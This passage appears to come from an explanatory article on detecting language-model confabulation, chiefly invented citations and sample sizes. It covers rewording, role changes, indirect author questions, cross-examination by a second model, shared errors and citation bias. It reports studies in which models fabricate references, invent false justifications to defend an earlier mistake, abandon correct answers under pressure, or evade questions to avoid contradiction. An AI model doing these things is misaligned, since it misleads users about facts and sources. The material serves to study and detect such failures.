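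The verifier's usefulness depended on which facts it had stored. In a test containing only false answers about senators, rewording alone caught 97 percent of them. Adding the verifier, Guanaco, to the score reduced this to 86 percent because it declined to answer many of the questions. A verifier's answer can also conflict with a true claim because the model has never stored the fact.

Agreement between models can be very informative about whether a reference is real. In Naser's audit, 16.5 percent of the titles that a single model cited matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 percent of those that two models cited and 95.6 percent of those that three or more cited. Filtering references by agreement will favour famous papers, since a real but obscure study may be stored in only one model.

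### Later tests of rewording

A question can also require a fact without asking for it directly. For example, a user could ask how many children in Tervonen and Adeyemi's study lived in damp homes if a quarter of them did. A model that has stored the total of 4,812 should answer 1,203. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) compared indirect questions in general with reworded and repeated ones. Each method used five answers per question, and the model abstained when the answers differed too much.

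| Five answers to | Claude 3 Sonnet: correct when it answered | Claude 3 Sonnet: abstained | Llama 3 70B: correct when it answered | Llama 3 70B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question | 82.3% | 12.9% | 79.4% | 3.5% |
| Reworded questions | 81.5% | 14.9% | 81.8% | 8.4% |
| Different questions needing the same fact | 85.8% | 34.2% | 81.1% | 12.1% |

Plain rewording did not help Claude and helped Llama only slightly, while making Llama abstain more often. The broader questions made the answers Claude gave more accurate, but it abstained on a third of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 72 to 56 percent. The best results came from letting the five instances discuss their answers over several turns, which is closer to cross-examination.

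Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, show why average accuracy can hide the effect of wording. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions with varied prompts. On a set based on Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right about 48 percent of the time. Its accuracy changed by only about one point between wordings because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Yet its answer changed at least once on 42 percent of the questions.

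The errors also differed by subject. Most wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions stayed the same when the prompt changed. On a set of medical exam questions, many more of the wrong answers varied, as one would expect from guesses. For these two sets, however, the researchers changed only the order of the examples or answer options, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of rewording.

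None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026, and most required only short answers. They support rewording as a way to expose some guesses that repeated sampling misses, but they don't establish how often rewording would expose an invented sample size in a current model's reply.

### Changing the role

The operator could also keep the question the same and change the persona that answers it. The same model might reply as the senior epidemiologist, a first-year student, the plain Assistant and a sceptical librarian who checks sources. The table lists some possible answers to a question about a cited study's sample size.

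| Epidemiologist | Student | Assistant | Librarian | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,812 | 4,812 | 4,812 | 4,812 | A stored number, which may be true or false, or a strong default |
| 4,812 | 3,940 | 5,206 | 2,750 | Confabulation |
| 4,812 | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | The expert role makes the model answer where it would otherwise abstain |
| 4,812 | Doesn't know | 4,812 | 4,812 | A stored number that doesn't fit the student's character |
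| 6,100 | 4,812 | 4,812 | 4,812 | The expert role has displaced the model's usual answer |

When a model in the student role answers "I don't know", that is poor evidence that the number is missing from its weights, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in the preschooler role showed. A refusal in the librarian role is also hard to interpret if the prompt asks for caution. When the model abstains in some roles, the operator can ask for a best guess in all four. Four different guesses would point to confabulation, while four identical ones would suggest that the weights held a number the model hadn't given in some roles.

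This procedure is only a proposal. No published experiment appears to have compared the same free-text specifics across such a set of roles and checked whether agreement predicts truth. Ji and colleagues did not measure whether the answers with and without a role gave the same details.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) contains a pair of prompts that would suit the test. One describes "an omniscient research librarian" who knows every answer with certainty, and the other describes a librarian "who models careful sourcing". Both librarians receive the same message from a user who is about to make an offer on a 1972 house in Cleveland. The paper uses the pair to contrast a fabricating character with an honest one, not to find out whether the network has stored a particular detail.

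The nearest experiment is by Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*. They gave five small open models 41 roles, including a doctor, a biologist, a lawyer and a chef, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested each role under 48 combinations of temperature, role wording and task wording. For each role, they compared the questions a model got right under all 48 combinations with those it got right under at least one.

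Even in the most stable model, Qwen2.5-14B, the two sets overlapped by only about 47 percent. The format of the task mattered more than the temperature. Switching roles also changed which questions the models answered correctly, even between related occupations such as doctor, physiologist and biologist. So a model that sometimes gets a question right can give a different answer when the role, or the sentence that assigns it, changes. Disagreement between the epidemiologist and librarian roles would be a reason to check a number, but wouldn't prove that it was invented.

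To validate the test, researchers could take several hundred studies, half of them real and half invented, and ask a model about each one in four roles. For comparison, they should collect the same number of replies about each study in a single role. If agreement across roles separated real studies from invented ones no better than agreement within one role, changing roles would not be worth the extra work.

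### Asking who wrote the paper

A citation allows a further test, because anyone who knows a paper should know more than its title. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared direct questions about whether a paper exists with indirect questions about who wrote it.

The researchers asked each of six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which produced 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

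| Model | Fabricated titles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 76.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 68.3% |

The direct test had three versions. One asked whether the reference existed, another added that a language model had generated it, and the last also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times at a temperature of 1. The score was the share of answers containing "yes".

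The indirect test worked as follows:

1. In three separate conversations, the researchers gave the model only the title and asked for the authors.
2. The same model compared the lists two at a time and rated their overlap from 0 to 100 percent. If either reply was not a list of authors, the overlap was 0.
3. The average of these ratings was the score.

Suppose the epidemiologist had called the 2011 study "Damp Housing and Childhood Asthma". When asked who wrote it, the model names Tervonen and Adeyemi in one conversation, Tervonen and Lindqvist in another, and Moreau and Castellano in a third. If one shared name out of two counts as 50 percent, the three pairs of answers overlap by 50, 0 and 0 percent, and the average score is about 17 percent.

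For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect question separated real titles from fabricated ones better than any direct question. For GPT-4, the two types of question did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the simplest direct one. Averaging the indirect and direct scores worked best for every model. None of the methods did well on the smaller Llama models.

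An open question is a better test than a yes-or-no question because invented details rarely match by chance. A model that tends to say yes can confirm a fabricated paper every time it is asked, but it is much less likely to invent the same two author surnames in three separate answers. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

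The conversations must be separate for the same reason. If the operator asks who wrote the study after the epidemiologist has cited it in the same conversation, the network can copy the names. Even a new conversation fails as a test if the question contains the answer or if the chat service carries over notes from earlier chats.

The indirect test can pass a fabricated title that resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three conversations, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title about exploratory data analysis, two of three replies named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) also describes fabricated titles that closely paraphrase real ones and author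 lists that recombine surnames from the right field.

The opposite error is to treat a real title as invented, which happens when the network has stored the title but not its authors. Asking for the first author is fairer than asking for the year, because GPT-4.1 recalled years poorly in the test by Niimi, and a model that gives three different years for a paper may still have stored the paper.

All six models are long out of date, and apparently nobody has directly replicated the experiment on newer ones. The experiment also covered only computer science, where many papers are freely available online. Results could differ in another field, such as asthma research.

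### Stored facts that fail

Rewording can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise give. Feng and colleagues looked at cases in which all five instances of a model eventually agreed on the right answer. In the first round, before the instances had seen each other's answers, 19 percent of their answers were wrong. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that the model had learned the fact, though an instance might also have been following the majority.

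They examined 45 of these cases by hand. In 42 percent, the new question differed greatly in wording from the original. In 22 percent, a wrong answer was more popular in that context, and in 20 percent, extra information in the question was more closely associated with a different answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on the same kind of failure and also treats it as a sign that the model may have the knowledge.

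Sometimes the new question isn't equivalent to the original. "How many children enrolled?" and "How many children completed the study?" have different right answers whenever some children drop out. A program that treated these questions as paraphrases would judge a model inconsistent for answering both correctly. When Feng and colleagues had a language model check their generated questions, about 5 percent did not require the original fact. Ganesh and colleagues did not check whether their automatic paraphrases kept the same meaning, so some of the changed answers they counted may have been correct because the question had changed.

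Before seeing the results, the operator should decide which differences between answers count as contradictions. Elazar and colleagues don't count it as a contradiction if a model gives a city as someone's birthplace in one answer and its country in another. "About 4,800" and "4,812" are also compatible.

A failed rewording test is weaker evidence against a detail that has already passed repeated sampling. In the earlier illustration, a detail that passed repeated sampling had a 75 percent chance of being encoded (odds of 3 to 1). Suppose that 85 percent of the encoded details that reach this stage also pass the rewording test, as do 50 percent of the fabricated ones. Passing raises the odds to 3 × 0.85/0.50 = 5.1, or a probability of about 84 percent. Failing lowers them to 3 × 0.15/0.50 = 0.9, or about 47 percent. These pass rates must come from details that have already passed repeated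 sampling, because the fabrications left at that stage are the more stable ones.

### False references that pass

A false reference can appear in the training data often enough for a network to learn it. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. According to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), almost 400 publications had cited it, although neither the article nor its journal existed. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames these citations on sloppy writing and quality control, and possibly a bug in reference software.

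A network that had learned this reference could output the same author names in every conversation, whatever the wording or role, so the reference would pass all of these tests.

Such cases are probably a small share of what models fabricate today. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2 to 98.4 percent. The models rarely reproduced any part of the fabricated references already in the literature. They generally made up new ones, which repeated sampling or indirect questions are more likely to catch.

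False references are becoming more common, however. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* reports that the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer and Utrecht University investigated more than 136,000 academic articles. The share citing a non-existent publication rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 by 2026. If later papers copy these references, future models may learn some of them.

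Copied references can also mislead someone who looks one up. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. A list of papers that cite Tervonen and Adeyemi's study therefore isn't enough to confirm that it exists, and the operator needs to find the study itself.

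## Cross-examination by a second model

The operator can have a second model do the questioning instead of writing every question in advance. The second model can choose each question based on the previous answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of rewordings.

A second model can serve as an examiner or as a witness. An examiner questions the epidemiologist and looks for contradictions among the answers. A witness, such as the verifier in SAC3, answers the same question as the epidemiologist, and the operator compares the two answers.

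The two roles give evidence about different networks. If the epidemiologist gives an examiner three incompatible dates, the epidemiologist's network probably has no date stored. If a witness can't name the study, its weights may lack a study that the epidemiologist's weights contain. But a witness can expose a falsehood that the epidemiologist repeats consistently, which an examiner looking only for contradictions would miss.

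In practice the roles overlap. An examiner that has stored the right answer may reject a claim without finding any contradiction.

### The LM vs LM procedure

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed the idea from the questioning of witnesses in court. In their main example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under examination answers a factual question in the form of a claim.
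2. The examiner receives the claim and writes opening questions, such as who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The first model answers them one at a time.
3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Here the first model has named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage, so the examiner asks for more about him.
4. The examiner gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Any other reply counts as a rejection.

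The verdict on Hera was "incorrect", because the first model's own answers had given the title to Hymenaeus.

The experiments used models that are now dated: GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and Meta's early open model LLaMA-7B. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA's. A model examining its own claims can't draw on facts missing from the weights that produced them. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA, it may have rejected some claims based on its own knowledge rather than on inconsistencies in LLaMA's answers.

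The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, and the models answered them closed-book. They compared cross-examination with simpler baselines, including asking the model whether it was sure and telling it in advance to say "I don't know" when uncertain. For GPT-3 and LLaMA, they also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens as a baseline.

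The table shows ChatGPT examining itself, with the majority verdict of three examinations. Precision and recall here refer to finding false claims.

| Benchmark | "Are you sure?": precision | "Are you sure?": recall | Cross-examination: precision | Cross-examination: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 82.3% | 25.2% | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 79.9% | 17.9% | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 85.2% | 29.1% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
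| PopQA | 78.4% | 35.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain was in recall. When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT stood by most of its false claims.

ChatGPT answered 45.6 percent of the PopQA questions correctly. Given the precision and recall in the table, about 82 percent of the claims that passed cross-examination would be true, and about 15 percent of the true claims would fail. On TriviaQA, where ChatGPT answered 77.2 percent correctly, about 94 percent of the claims that passed would be true.

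Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to the follow-up questions, but their numbers are ambiguous. They compare examinations without follow-ups to the majority verdict of three full examinations. Compared with one full examination, leaving out the follow-ups lowered F1 by only 0.2 to 3.9 points for GPT-3 and LLaMA. If the version without follow-ups was also a single examination, most of the reported gain came from repeating the procedure.

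In a further test, the researchers told the models to make false claims, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99 percent of its own false claims by majority verdict. This is encouraging for cases where a character says something that the network's stored facts contradict. An invented sample size is harder to catch, because the network has no true figure to output when questioned.

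The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 percent of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the first model had also answered some of the examiner's questions wrongly. For example, it claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, and said eight again when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have stored a consistent set of false facts.

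### Cross-examining the epidemiologist

None of the four benchmarks contains references, so the following examination is invented. The claim being examined is that Tervonen and Adeyemi's 2011 cohort study followed 4,812 children and found that asthma was 37 percent more common in damp homes.

| Examiner's question | Epidemiologist's answer | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| How many children took part? | 4,812 | Nothing, because the number is already in the claim |
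| Where did the researchers recruit them? | At maternity clinics in Tampere | A plausible detail with nothing to compare it to |
| In which years were the children born? | 2004 to 2006 | A limit on what a 2011 study could have measured |
| At what age did the researchers assess them for asthma? | Eight | A contradiction |
| Has anyone confirmed the result? | Yes, Okafor and Brandt in 2014 | Another unsupported specific |

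The oldest children turned eight in 2012, so a study published in 2011 couldn't have assessed any of them at that age. The contradiction appears only when the examiner considers the publication year, the birth years and the age together.

At least one of those three details must be false, but the study could still be real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports that when models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they also gave the right journal 97.1 percent of the time and the right year 95.8 percent, but the right list of authors only 51.7 percent. Usually the model had the first author right and invented the others. An examiner that rejected a study over inconsistent co-authors would reject many real ones. An inconsistent year seems to be a worse sign, but it isn't conclusive, because when a model gave a real title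 without a working identifier, the year was right only 65.0 percent of the time.

Examiners asked for evidence in about 30 percent of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read. Asking for confirmation is risky because a model in an expert role may back one invented study with another, and a careless examiner may accept the second as support for the first.

### Consistent answers from invented people

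Newer examiner models can keep questioning for much longer. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to interrogate chatbots that played particular people. GPT-5 asked each one 50 questions, 40 of which built on earlier answers, and then repeated the opening ones. A second model picked out checkable claims for a web search, and a third looked for contradictions. The researchers tested eight groups of ten personas and put 63 real people through the same process.

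The table gives results for the real people and four of the groups. An answer is substantive if it addresses the question without evading it.

| Group | Answers free of contradiction | Substantive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% |

Consistent LLM rarely contradicted itself, but it gave irrelevant or evasive answers to four out of five questions. An operator who counted only contradictions would have rated it above the real people. The epidemiologist could also pass by answering every question about the cohort with general remarks about damp.

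DeepPersona and Nemotron are a bigger problem for using cross-examination to test stored facts. Their characters are synthetic, yet they contradicted themselves less often than the real people did. They had profiles to draw on, and their earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so the model could keep an invented life consistent without having learned anything about it in training. Some also evaded more questions, which helped them avoid contradictions. A model could similarly keep an invented cohort study consistent through a long interrogation, so passing in a single continuous conversation is weak evidence that the network has encoded the study.

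### Other models as witnesses

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, measured how much it helps to sample from several models. Their program gives different models varied wordings of a prompt, and a judge model compares each sentence of the original reply with every answer. They tested it on FELM, a set of 847 questions and replies in which people had marked the errors. The table shows how well three methods detected replies containing errors.

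| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| New method, samples from one model | 77.2 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| New method, samples from several models | 83.8 | 53.2 | 65.1 |

Using several models reduced false alarms but hardly affected recall, and every version missed almost half of the faulty replies. For individual sentences, using several models raised F1 by less than one point.

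A second model helps more when it is more accurate than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports AUROC scores for many pairs of small open models, in which the second model is always at least five points more accurate than the one being tested. On TriviaQA, checking a tiny version of Gemma against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.826, compared with 0.716 for semantic entropy. When Qwen checked Llama 3 8B, which is much closer to it in ability, the corresponding scores on a multiple-choice test were 0.760 and 0.744. Much of the benefit in the first case may come from using a more accurate model, and a website operator already running a leading model may not have a more accurate one to use.

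When checking a reference, asking the same model again may be almost as useful as asking another. In Naser's audit, titles that one model cited in at least two of three runs matched real papers 88.9 percent of the time, about as often as titles that two models cited. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups contain different references.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot, used a second model, Gemini, to judge finished reference lists. Gemini flagged nine of ten invented references in student bibliographies and missed one whose title resembled a real publication. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Gemini may also have searched the web, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well it can check references from memory.

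*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual debate procedure, in which each model first answers alone and then revises its answer over several rounds after reading what the others wrote. According to *The Confident Liar* (2026), studies have found that debate can reduce hallucination, but most of them scored only the final answer and not the arguments that led to it. The answers from before the debate are more useful for detecting fabrication, because a model that has read about Tervonen and Adeyemi can repeat their names without having stored anything about them.

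### When a model defends its first mistake

A model that makes an early error can go on to invent support for it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

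The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and ChatGPT nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. When the answer was wrong, the researchers took the false statement from the justification and asked the same model about it separately. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its false statements as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

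These rates may overstate what the models had worked out. In the checks on prime numbers, the right reply was always "no", so a model that tended to say no would have done well. The models are also old. Telling them to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, and current reasoning models do this by default. But a reply already in the conversation can still influence what follows. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this effect to association, since each repetition of a false statement strengthens the link between the question and the wrong answer.

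The LM vs LM procedure is vulnerable to this problem because it reminds the first model of its claim and includes earlier rounds in the prompt. After citing the 2011 study, the epidemiologist might supply a journal, a funder and a follow-up paper that are all consistent with each other.

A model defending a false answer may contradict itself. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes dialogues in which a model begins with a hallucinated answer and then repeatedly changes its position. Asked to name a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, one model answered *The Book of Mormon*. When questioned, it briefly gave the correct title, then returned to its first answer and defended it. An examiner that read only the last reply would have missed these changes, which were the most useful evidence.

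The remedy is to put each question to the first model in a separate conversation, as in the indirect questions about a paper's authors. Only the first model has to start afresh, so the examiner can keep a full record and use one answer to choose the next question. In the invented examination, the examiner would ask for the children's birth years in one conversation and their age at assessment in another, without mentioning the earlier answers. A network that had stored the study should still give compatible details, but one that was guessing would have no earlier answers in the conversation to match.

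### Giving up a correct answer

A model may also abandon a correct answer because the questioner seems to disagree. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment that puts several kinds of pressure on a model, including contradicting it, insisting repeatedly and stating that a trusted reference confirms a false answer. Later prompts try to bring the right answer back, for example by telling the model to set aside the user's claims and answer from its own knowledge.

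Cross-examination can easily apply the same pressure. Cohen and colleagues instructed GPT-3, as examiner, to ask questions "in order to prove that the claim is wrong", whereas they instructed ChatGPT to verify the claim. An examiner with GPT-3's instructions might ask, "Wasn't the study actually published in 2009?" If the epidemiologist then changes the year to 2009, the new answer could be a recovered fact or mere agreement with the examiner.

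Neutral questions avoid some of this difficulty. The examiner can ask for the year without suggesting one, and it shouldn't express doubt between questions. If the epidemiologist retracts a detail, the operator can ask for it again in several new conversations. If the same detail returns every time, the epidemiologist probably retracted it because of the pressure, although the detail could still be something false that the model learned.

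### Errors that models share

A second model can confirm a false answer because it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

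Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, about 2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they instead both fail on 10 percent of the questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, about 8 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong.

Choosing a witness from a different developer brought a small benefit on these tests. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard. On the second, the difference was about 7 points, with a further 8 for models built on the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the operator has to weigh a witness's accuracy against its greater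 chance of repeating another strong model's mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of them and gave the same wrong answer to 10. Ding estimated that about 31 percent, or about five, would match by chance, given how often each model favoured particular answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could have been chance.

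Consulting more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

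Two models are probably less likely to invent the same reference than to choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, because there are far more possible wrong references. Naser's figures fit this, since most titles that two models both cited were real. Shared errors are more likely for details with an obvious default, such as the name of a famous researcher, and for false references that both models learned from the same papers. Checking in a separate conversation doesn't help with a falsehood the model learned in training, and neither does using another developer's model if it trained on the same text.

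Models from one family may also cite the same things because they were trained in the same way. Most pairs of models in Naser's audit shared 15 to 25 percent of all the titles that either cited, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 percent. If one of them confirmed the other's citation, that would be weaker evidence than confirmation from an unrelated model.

### Does a citation sway the examiner?

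An examiner might give the epidemiologist's claim more credit because it comes with a named study and a professional title. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how citations affected seven models' responses to 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true and half false. They presented claims with a real citation, with an invented one and with none.

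The paper reports that citations increased "hallucination" in all seven models, but it uses an unusual definition. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked a reply as a hallucination if the reply got the claim wrong. A reply that denies a true claim or accepts a false one therefore counts as a hallucination, even if it invents nothing. The table shows the results for claims with an invented citation.

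| Model | True claims: error rate | True claims: change from no citation, in points | False claims: errors compared with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

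Llama, GPT and Claude grew more sceptical when a claim had an invented citation attached. They rejected more true claims and accepted fewer false ones, with error rates on false claims falling by between 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. The Gemma models and Phi-4 made more mistakes on both kinds of claim. They look more trusting of false claims, but their error rates on these rose by less than 5 points.

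The journal's prestige made almost no difference to any model. If the models had been deferring to authority, citing a leading journal should have influenced them more than citing an obscure one.

Some of the scepticism may have been justified. If a prompt attributes a true fact to a paper that doesn't exist, the attribution is false, and a model that rejected the whole statement for that reason would count as hallucinating. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, but half of all the citations came from a different field from the claim, so many of the real papers had nothing to do with the statement attributed to them.

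*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found a more worrying effect. It tested three older models on false claims, presented either alone or with invented citations. The table shows the percentage of replies counted as hallucinated.

| Model | No citation | Randomly chosen source | Source that suits the topic |
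|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5 | 77.9 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 63.6 | 61.0 |

This study used only false claims, so it can't show whether citations also made the models doubt true ones. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1, which had no internet access, decided which replies were hallucinated, and it was 75.2 percent accurate on a separate test of such judgments. It was told to judge the claim if it couldn't confirm the citation, but in one published example it marked a reply as hallucinated because the source was implausible. Some of the increase could therefore come from how GPT-4.1 reacted to the citations. But a rise of nearly 40 points in GPT-4o mini is hard to explain by labelling alone, and it contrasts with the fall that Khurana and colleagues found in the newer GPT 5.4 mini.

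Neither study had a model give its verdict after a cross-examination, so the size of the effect on an examiner is unknown. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model. The operator can measure the effect by giving the examiner claims already known to be true or false, with and without citations, and comparing the verdicts.

The operator can also limit what the examiner sees. The examiner can assess the statement that damp homes raise the risk of asthma without seeing the citation or being told that the speaker is a senior epidemiologist. The operator should submit the claim that Tervonen and Adeyemi published such a study in 2011 separately. Otherwise the examiner may reject the link with asthma because the study is invented, or accept the study because the link is real.
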